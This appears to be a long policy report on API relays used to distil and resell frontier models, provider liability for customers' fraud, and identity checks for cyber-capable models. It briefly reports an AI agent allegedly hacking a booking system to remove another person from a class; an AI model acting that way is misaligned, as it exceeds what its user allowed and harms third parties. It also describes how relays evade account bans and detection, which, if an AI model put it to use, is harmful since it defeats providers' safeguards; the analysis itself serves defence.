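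In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Buyers used that access to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. According to CNAS, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The victims were the Azure customers whose keys the group stole and the people in the images. Of the two groups, only the customers would have seen signs of the misuse on a bill.

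### What Anthropic found

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using relays to copy Claude's abilities. The alleged method was distillation, training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic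 closed.

Anthropic had to show both that the accounts were connected and that a particular company was behind them. For DeepSeek, it found accounts with the same payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, and used data attached to the requests to trace them to individual researchers. For Moonshot, similar data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of requests with the company's published product plans, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own systems.

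This is a plausible way to identify a customer behind a relay, but outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the three companies, supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthened the case for those limits. Critics called the complaint hypocritical because AI developers train on other people's work. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the 24,000 accounts were fake.

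The number of accounts is probably the most reliable part of the announcement, since Anthropic runs the system the accounts used. Anthropic's attribution of the accounts to three companies requires more trust. It is harder still to establish how much the companies gained. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

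By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times February's total for all three companies. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests competitors were buying from the same relays.

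Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. A limit on individual accounts low enough to catch this would also catch most ordinary customers.

### How many relays are there?

In September 2026 the security firm Team Cymru published a count of relay servers, which news outlets reported as either 10,000 or 80,000. Markovic (2026) explains in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* that the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so pressure on one or two hosts would achieve little.

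Both figures count servers, not businesses. One operator may run hundreds, while another may use a single server to share a subscription with friends. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that companies commonly use this kind of software to save money on repeated requests. Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 servers and found that they carried traffic mostly from China to Western AI services.

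The studies also found different software. Almost all of Team Cymru's first 10,867 relays ran two related programs, sub2api and Claude Relay Service, while almost every relay Lenhard examined used one-api or new-api. Each study probably covered only part of the market.

Team Cymru could measure the traffic but not read it. Seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic sent 58 times as much data as they received. This could indicate large-scale automated querying, but coding tools also send much more data than they receive because they resend files and earlier conversation with each request.

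Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. Relays also take WeChat Pay and Alipay, the main Chinese payment apps. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese rose in the days after American companies released new models. The buyers may have been distillers or programmers who wanted to try the new models, but Chainalysis says it can't confirm the cause from its data.

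### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

A relay's buyers can't see which model answers their requests. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the German research centre CISPA, tested 24 models advertised by three popular services, using questions designed to reveal a model's identity. Eleven appeared to be different from the model advertised. One service's GPT-4o-mini, for instance, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download for free.

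To check the method, the researchers tested it on honest and dishonest services they had built. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions, so errors alone are very unlikely to explain eleven failures. But some of the mismatches were not downgrades. A request for GPT-5-mini seemed to reach the larger GPT-5, which is more likely carelessness than fraud.

The most alarming result was on questions from a US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% through each of the three services. In the identity test, all three appeared to be serving the right model. The services may have changed the model's settings or instructions, or the test may have missed a substitution. In either case, someone who relied on the answers for medical research would have reached the wrong conclusion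 about Gemini.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 services. They compared each service's answers with those from the official API on questions that cheaper models tended to get wrong. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price differed noticeably from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the results suggest a link with price but don't firmly establish it.

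A service could pass the test and still be cheating. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, their method detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model went from passing to failing or the reverse.

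They also checked the billing. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Account balances showed that at least one service charged for the extra tokens. If a relay offers an 80% discount but adds 4,200 tokens to a 500-token question, the buyer pays for 4,700 tokens at a fifth of the official price. That is the official price of 940 tokens, nearly double what the question would cost if sent directly.

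None of this shows how common cheating is across the market. Zhang and colleagues tested three services they chose partly for popularity. Wu and colleagues excluded services that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface, which probably left out much of the Chinese market. They also didn't investigate how each service got its accounts, so some of the 20 may be lawful gateways.

Buyers also give up their privacy. Okta warns that a relay can read every request it forwards and may leak or sell the contents. Anthropic says relays have sold customers' conversations to AI companies as training data. A developer who uses a relay to save money on a work project may be handing over their employer's code.

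### Where the comparison with transaction laundering holds

Relays and launderers both hide the real customer behind an approved one and spread their business over many accounts so that losing one doesn't stop them. Checks at sign-up can miss both because an account's use can change afterward. An AI account, for example, can belong to a real person with a valid card and start carrying strangers' requests the next day.

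But a closed account costs a relay much less than it cost a counterfeiter. A counterfeiter whose merchant account was closed in 2012 could lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue and wait days or weeks for a new account, while a relay loses the account and any unspent credit. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large relay, lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

Closing accounts can still work if the provider does it fast enough. When researchers reported booters' accounts to PayPal, the average life of an account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. Suppose a relay pays $10 for an account and earns $2 a day from it. The same fall would turn its profit of $5.60 per account into a loss of $3.80. A relay that gets its accounts for nothing, from free credits or stolen keys, would still make money at 3.1 days.

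**A relay mixes many buyers' requests.** One account may send a student's essay request, a programmer's debugging question and a company's distillation queries within the same minute. This makes the harmful requests harder to find, and banning the account also cuts off the student. The student has broken the provider's terms, but most people would not consider that as serious as fraud. The phone-case shop that fronts for an illegal pharmacy, by contrast, may have no real customers, so closing its account hurts only the pharmacy and its buyers.

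**The provider can read relayed requests.** CNAS sorts the evidence of misuse into four kinds: the requests themselves, the customer's identity, the network the requests come from, and behaviour over time. A relay can disguise the last three, but it has to send the requests in readable form for the model to answer them. Acquirers have no equivalent evidence, though providers can also lack it under zero data retention or when customers use a cloud platform.

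A provider could therefore improve on the test purchases that researchers used against counterfeiters. It could buy access from a relay, send a unique sentence, and see which of its accounts the sentence arrived through. The relay's operator could not easily deny the connection. But each request exposes only one account, so 1,000 test requests to the network with 20,000 accounts would reveal at most 5% of them.

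**Misuse leads to a payment dispute only when the card is stolen.** A distiller gets the answers it wanted, so it has no reason to dispute the charge, and the person in a fake image was never charged. If a relay buys credit with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the payment, and the model provider, as the merchant, has to return the money. The payment may also count twice in Visa's ratio. Card rules therefore already give providers a financial reason to stop relays that use stolen cards, but not relays that pay their bills.

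### Proposals for stopping relays

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, a Lawfare article by Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), reports that about six tenants of an office building in Beijing sell access to American models. They and similar sellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan. The article argues that the US government already has the tools to act against them. CNAS also wants the government to act, but thinks some of the tools have gaps.

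One gap concerns the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. CNAS proposes adding relays that took part in distillation, and foreign gateways that served as conduits and did not check their customers adequately. But export rules did not clearly cover API access, so a listing might not stop Anthropic from answering a relay's requests. CNAS therefore also recommends an emergency presidential order and two new laws. A House committee unanimously approved one of the bills, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April 2026. CNAS was writing in June, before the Commerce Department's November rule on remote use of advanced chips, so the gap may now be smaller.

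Sanctions would work best against a company that wants to keep its name, such as Alibaba. CNAS acknowledges that a relay can close and reopen under a new name, and proposes that providers look more closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, payment channels or equipment with a listed one. Mastercard searches its list of dropped merchants in much the same way, and such searches can produce false matches.

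CNAS also wants providers, cloud platforms and gateways to share warning signs quickly through an industry forum. This would help with campaigns that split their requests among several providers, none of which sees the whole pattern. Members would exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious requests, so they could compare requests without revealing the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if the sender alters one word, and distillers send thousands of variations. The forum would therefore need codes that also match near-copies, although these would sometimes match innocent requests too.

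The law is also unclear on what companies may share. Competition law makes rivals cautious about exchanging information, and the Stored Communications Act limits what companies may disclose about their customers. CNAS asks the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that companies may lawfully share technical signals without the content of requests. Such guidance would ease some of the companies' fear, but it would not give wrongly flagged customers a way to appeal.

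Gateways may be easier to deal with than relays. CNAS points out that a service such as OpenRouter holds the information that links a request to its sender but has no obligation to share it. A provider could require this in its contract with the gateway, much as Mastercard requires facilitators to hand over their vetting records. A lawful gateway would probably agree, because it can't operate without access to the models. Distillers would then have to rely more on relays, which would ignore such a contract.

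Pressure on payments looks less promising than it did against counterfeiters. CNAS wants the Treasury to warn banks about relays, but buyers in China can pay through WeChat or Alipay, and Visa had little success even with Chinese banks that belonged to its own network. The supply side may be more vulnerable because merchants who open accounts in bulk need virtual cards that American companies will accept. The firms that issue those cards could look for customers who use them to open hundreds of AI accounts.

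*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* objects more broadly that restrictions can fail to stop determined people while harming legitimate developers and researchers. It condemns fraud but supports making distillation and AI's benefits widely available. If Anthropic sold access in China, many of the honest buyers would have less reason to use a relay, and the dishonest ones would have fewer people to hide among. But Anthropic says it stays out for national security reasons. Lifting the ban also would not win back buyers who choose relays for their price, which is 2% of the official one.

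## Who pays for a customer's misuse: courts and bills, 2022 to 2026

Closing a fraudster's account does not repay the people the fraudster has already cheated. Acquirers must cover chargebacks when a shop disappears. US law puts no comparable duty on AI model providers, so a victim who wants money from one has to sue.

Suppose a company opens an account with a model provider and builds a tool that writes text messages posing as the recipient's bank. It sells the tool to fraudsters, who take $5,000 each from 400 people. After the first 100 victims, the provider's classifier flags the company's requests, but nobody looks at the flag for two months. By the time the provider closes the account, the victims have lost $2 million, $1.5 million of it after the flag. The company paid the provider $3,000 in fees and has since vanished.

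### The claims a victim could bring

| Claim | What the provider must have known or done | Main obstacle for these victims |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failed to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen | Courts are reluctant to make a business protect strangers from someone else's crime |
| Product liability | Supplied a defective product, in some cases even if it was careful | The victims lost only money |
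| Aiding and abetting | Knew of the wrong and gave substantial help | The provider didn't know about this fraud |
| Contributory infringement | Intended its service to be a means of copying | It applies to copyright, not fraud |

Victims' best option is probably to sue for negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable (liable however careful they were). Victims would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult while the industry has few settled standards, although evidence that the company left a flag unread for two months would help their case.

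Courts have started to treat some AI systems as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. But that case concerned harm to the chatbot's own user, a teenager who died. In most US states, product liability covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, and many courts limit negligence claims similarly. That limit would not block a family's claim if the company's tool had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died.

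The 1996 law that protects internet companies from claims over their users' posts might not protect the provider, because its own model wrote the messages. Courts have not settled that question.

### When knowing about misuse is enough

Visa won *Perfect 10* in 2007, but in 2022 a federal trial judge in California let a similar claim against it go ahead. Serena Fleites said that a boyfriend had posted a sexual video of her at age 13 on Pornhub. She sued Visa and MindGeek, the site's owner. In *Fleites v. MindGeek*, Judge Cormac Carney ruled that she had alleged enough to pursue a claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to profit from such videos. Carney reasoned that a court could infer that Visa meant to help if it knew what MindGeek was selling and kept processing its payments.

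Carney had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish that Visa had done anything wrong. Other courts also need not follow it. But within days, it led Visa and Mastercard to suspend payments to MindGeek's advertising business.

Under this reasoning, a model provider risks liability if it keeps a customer after learning that the customer's business is criminal. In the fraud example, nobody at the provider had read the flag. If an employee had read it and left the account open for the fees, the victims would have a much stronger case.

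The Supreme Court was more cautious about such inferences in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. They said the companies knew Islamic State was using their services and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting meant "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and that the companies had treated Islamic State like their other users.

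A provider that knows some of its million customers are probably fraudsters is in much the same position. But the Court did not rule out claims against a company that provides its service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that selling it to terrorists could amount to helping with an attack. A model exceptionally good at hacking might be that dangerous. A court might also see a model provider as less passive than Twitter, which carried and recommended messages written by other people.

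In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case about an internet service provider. Music companies had relied on more than 163,000 notices of piracy by Cox's subscribers. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees while cutting off people who didn't pay their bills. A jury had awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

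The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on contributory infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this claim now requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the company encouraged the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. *Perfect 10* had also allowed liability when a company knew of the copying and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept that basis for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

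After *Cox*, a provider could receive thousands of complaints about a customer's piracy, keep the customer, and not be liable for contributory infringement on those facts alone. A general-purpose AI model is not tailored to crime, even when a customer's fraud tool that runs on it is. But *Cox* doesn't prevent a fraud victim from suing the model's provider for negligence, and it doesn't protect a provider accused of infringing copyright itself because its model produced the copy.

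### Four rules applied to the fraud tool

Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes making AI providers liable for their customers' acts. His article in The Regulatory Review, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, responds to the FAIRR Act, a Senate bill that would make providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers take reasonable preventive steps. Solowey says a brokerage firm with its own compliance staff can prevent a violation more cheaply than the developer of a general model can. He says even an individual could get legal advice about one plan for less than a provider would spend guarding against every possible violation. He also expects lawyers to sue the provider whenever they can, because it has more money than the person who broke the law.

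This argument is convincing when users want to obey the law. A fraudster could prevent the fraud most easily, but that doesn't help in choosing a liability rule. Once the fraudster has vanished, either the victims bear the loss or the law moves it to the provider or another company, such as the victims' bank.

Under a negligence rule with a duty to monitor reasonably, the provider would pay if it failed to do what a careful provider would have done. In an earlier example, a human review cost $20 and 9% of flags were right. If each correct flag prevents $1.5 million of fraud, a review prevents $135,000 on average, so leaving flags unread for two months looks careless. Cases are harder when the classifier missed the fraud and the court has to decide how good the classifier should have been.

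The victims also need evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, says courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. A text message that claims to be from a bank is weaker evidence, because a real bank might have asked the model for the same words. Under zero data retention, the requests that could show whether the customer was a real bank no longer exist.

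The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, has written a model state bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under the bill's full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026), victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. A $2 million fraud would presumably fall well short of a catastrophe, even if it were one of 1,000 similar frauds that together cost $2 billion.

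Some people want to apply strict liability more widely. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would compensate all 400 victims, but it would also give providers the incentive Hamdani identified to drop some customers who do more good than harm.

A **safe harbour** protects providers that meet a set standard, so its effect depends on what the standard requires. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act offered developers a shield from liability if they disclosed information about a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). A provider could publish all of that information without ever reviewing its misuse flags.

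The table assumes that the customer can't pay and that the court allows claims for purely financial losses:

| Rule | Provider pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for customers' acts | $0 | $2 million |
| Negligence, if a careful provider would have closed the account at the first flag | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm only | $0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability for all harm | $2 million | $0 |
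| Negligence, with a safe harbour for disclosing how the model works | $0 | $2 million |
| Negligence, with a safe harbour for reviewing flags promptly | $1.5 million, because it didn't review them | $500,000 |

### Does looking for misuse make a provider liable?

The incentive to "play dumb" that worried Javadi and colleagues has arisen before in American law. In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, CompuServe was found not liable in a similar case because it did not review the content it carried. Congress passed the 1996 law partly to remove this penalty for moderating.

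*Taamneh* and *Cox* have reduced the problem in the United States, because general knowledge of misuse is no longer enough to establish the claims they cover. The problem remains in negligence, where a flag warns the provider about a particular customer, not just a general risk.

Suppose a provider has 50 customers like the one in the example. If it never monitors them, they do $100 million of damage. If it monitors them and acts at once on 48 of the 50 flags, those 48 customers do $500,000 of damage each and the other two do the full $2 million each, for a total of $28 million. Monitoring therefore prevents $72 million of harm. But under a rule that penalizes a provider only for harm it had been warned about, the provider owes $3 million for the two flags it neglected, whereas it would owe nothing if it had never monitored.

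A safe harbour would remove the $3 million if the standard tolerated an occasional missed flag. Another solution is to hold the provider responsible for what it should have known. The provider that never monitored would then owe $1.5 million for each of the 50 customers, or $75 million, so monitoring would be much cheaper. This rule would also compensate more of the victims, but a court would have to decide what reasonable monitoring would have found.

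*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that better information about AI systems can make it easier for people to sue, but that companies also benefit from knowing which practices they could defend in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it argues that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That seems right for a provider that acts on what its records show, but if a provider fails to act, those records are the best evidence victims have against it.

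A safe harbour should therefore probably depend on how a provider responds to warnings, not just on whether it has a monitoring system. Legislators could require the provider to review serious flags within a few days, record each decision, and let customers appeal. Without appeals, a provider could stay protected by closing every flagged account, and innocent customers would suffer for its mistakes. US regulators made a similar error when they protected banks that blocked legal bets.

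Since 2020, the EU has also passed the Digital Services Act, which lets companies that host other people's material keep their protection from liability when they search for illegal content in good faith. A model provider may not qualify, because its model generates the material.

### What Congress is considering

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may leave gaps, because the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law".

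Most of the new proposals try to close that gap. They deal with cases where a model does something its user didn't ask for, whereas an acquirer pays when its merchant cheats people on purpose.

The clearest example is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They call this part of the bill "ambitious" and say most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The bill also includes civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but a penalty normally goes to the government, not to the people harmed.

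Such a clause would most naturally cover actions like one in Australia that Axios described. A user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user had not asked for a hack, whereas the model behind the fraud tool did exactly what its customer wanted.

How much the clause covers depends on whose intentions count. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, the clause could cover almost any misuse that breaks the provider's rules, including fraudulent messages, since the provider never intended its model to write them. If it means unintended by the person using the model, the clause doesn't help the fraud victims. Many cases would fall in between. For example, a debt collector might tell an agent to be aggressive, and the agent might then threaten people with lawsuits that don't exist.

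An earlier bill made this distinction more explicitly. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, covered the risk that a model would commit theft, including "theft by false pretense", without meaningful human oversight. That text would have covered a model that ran a bank-message scam by itself, but probably not one run by a fraudster.

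| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Would it help the fraud victims? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Developers, for models' unintended actions against third parties | Probably not, unless "unintended" refers to the developer |
| CLAIM Act, October 2026 draft | Developers, for harm caused by their agents, even if they took reasonable care | Only if it covers an agent that follows a criminal's orders |
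| Hawley–Murphy bill, September 2026 | Developers for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, in hacking cases | No, because sending a false message isn't hacking |
| Senate duty of care draft, September 2026 | Developers, for failing to design against catastrophic risks | No |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Developers for defective systems, deployers for misuse or unauthorised changes | Possibly, if the victims can prove a defect |

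Trahan also wrote the CLAIM Act, which comes closest to strict liability. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Reports differ on how careful a developer would have to be under the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Roll Call describes liability for reckless design, while Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking capabilities. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, so it is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A recklessness standard would also again give an advantage to developers who don't look for risks.

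The Senate's duty of care draft comes from John Thune, the majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would apply only to the most advanced models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September, and in October the bill still seemed far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, contained a broader duty. It would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). A provider can foresee fraud, so that draft would have given the 400 victims a better argument than most of the later drafts.

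None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### How contracts pass the loss to customers

Even if a court orders a provider to pay, the provider's contract may let it recover the money from the customer. Business terms for AI services have typically required customers to cover (indemnify) the provider for claims that other people bring over the customer's app or its breaches of the terms. The terms also commonly cap what the provider owes the customer, often at about a year's fees.

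An indemnity from the tutoring company whose student misused its app might be worth a lot, because the company is honest and easy to find and has money, while one from the vanished fraud company would be worthless. Indemnities therefore protect the provider mainly against losses involving its better customers. They also give the provider less reason to monitor those customers, who will pay for any misuse it misses.

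Card networks pass fines down to merchants in the same way, but processors often withhold part of a high-risk merchant's revenue as security. A model provider that withheld 10% of the fraud company's fees would have $300 to cover $2 million of losses. For useful security, it would have to ask for a large deposit or proof of insurance, and many small developers could afford neither.

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. The institute's second model bill (2026), on product liability, would also void business contracts that move a developer's liability to someone else. These bans would protect the tutoring company, but they could also leave a provider paying for a customer's carelessness.

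The second bill also allows courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The companies then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. If a court found the fraud company 80% responsible and the provider 20%, the provider would pay the victims $2 million and have a claim for $1.6 million against a company that no longer exists. Of these proposals, this comes closest to an acquirer's duty to cover a bankrupt merchant's chargebacks, although the victims would first have to prove that the model was defective.

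The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer sued for misuse ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Large model providers usually are both, so they would often be the only defendants left.

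## Identity checks for access to AI models, tested against the record, 2025 to 2026

A provider with a legal claim against a dishonest customer still has to find that customer. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for government ID, and by 2026 Anthropic was asking some of its users for it too. Both companies hope the checks will prevent abuse and help them decide whom to trust with models that are good at hacking. Banks have made similar checks for decades, at great expense, so the AI companies' checks can be compared with the banks' record.

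### Who has to show ID

These are the main checks in use, with China's legal requirement for comparison. Persona is a company that checks identity documents for other firms.

| Check | Who faces it | What triggers it | What it collects | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Some API customers | Asking for certain models, features or programmes | Business records, a photo ID (sometimes with a selfie), or both | OpenAI and its contractors |
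| OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Security teams and researchers | An application | Business records or photo ID, plus a description of the security work | OpenAI, with Persona for business checks |
| Anthropic's identity check | Some users | Certain capabilities, routine checks or a flagged account | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie and measurements of the face | Persona, on Anthropic's instructions |
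| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams and researchers | An application | Photo ID, business registration, a description of the security work | Persona for the ID, Anthropic for the rest |
| China's real-name rule | Users of services that generate content | Wanting to post through the service | A phone number, ID number or equivalent | The service or a state identity system |

Singh (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced its check in April 2025, one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not individual users. Students using a tutoring app would therefore have stayed anonymous to OpenAI.

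The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and cannot verify another after 90 days. A business may have to describe its activities or its planned use of the models, and OpenAI may check its details against company or tax records. OpenAI is therefore collecting these businesses' stated line of business again, having stopped in 2022. A courier company and a fraudster might both request 50,000 messages about waiting parcels, but the courier can more easily produce a business registration consistent with that request.

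Persona stores the ID images, but Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, though it also lets Persona use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said a new policy on ID and face measurements would affect only a small group of users with flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The policy was meant to let those users appeal instead of losing their accounts. But a user whom a classifier flagged by mistake might have to submit a passport and a face scan to appeal.

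### Access to models that are good at hacking

A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to the bank's own testers and to a thief. OpenAI and Anthropic block much of this work for ordinary customers and relax the blocks for people they have vetted.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is only for organisations. It covers authorised attempts to break into systems and normally allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

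OpenAI's Daybreak has a defensive level, Blue, and an offensive level, Red, which is open only to organisations. Even Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised hacking model. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for that model only from internet addresses on an approved list, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Anthropic asks testing firms for more than identity. A firm applying for Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation, for example, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

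- A business registration at least a year old.
- Public information about its testing services.
- At least two testers with recognised certificates.
- Evidence of a job from the past 12 months, such as a test report or a client's reference.

A reputation for finding flaws is probably a better test than a passport, because a criminal would find it much harder to buy than a stolen passport or an old shell company.

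Both companies also limit how approved customers can share their access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell it, build it into products for outsiders or forward other people's requests. It has a separate programme for partners who serve customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a security firm offers. It will consider a service in which the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only a finished report, but it does not yet accept applications for products that let clients instruct the model.

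Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a person who can instruct the model directly may steer it towards an attack, while one who receives only a patch for a software flaw has far less opportunity to do so. It therefore matters less who the end user is when the user receives only the patch. An acquirer has no similar way to make an unknown merchant safe. But withholding direct access to the model works only for narrow products, since a tutoring app, for example, has to let students ask questions.

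The programmes also make stolen access less valuable. In Defense Access, API keys currently expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting them in favour of safer ways to connect. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. These measures should hurt thieves who sell stolen keys, but they do less to stop an approved researcher who signs in and then forwards a friend's requests.

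OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company has published how many approved customers later misused their access or how many honest applicants it turned away.

### Refusals and appeals

Some honest applicants can't qualify even if they prove their identity. A tester who works alone is limited to the lowest level at both companies, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed further grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was also cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions may be sensible, but they depend on an applicant's country and clients rather than on any wrongdoing.

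OpenAI has also made mistakes. It removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals after a fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, on the company's developer forum, CHENCHAOHSUN blamed a failed check on software misreading a document's language. The reply was that the system didn't allow a second attempt and support staff couldn't reset it.

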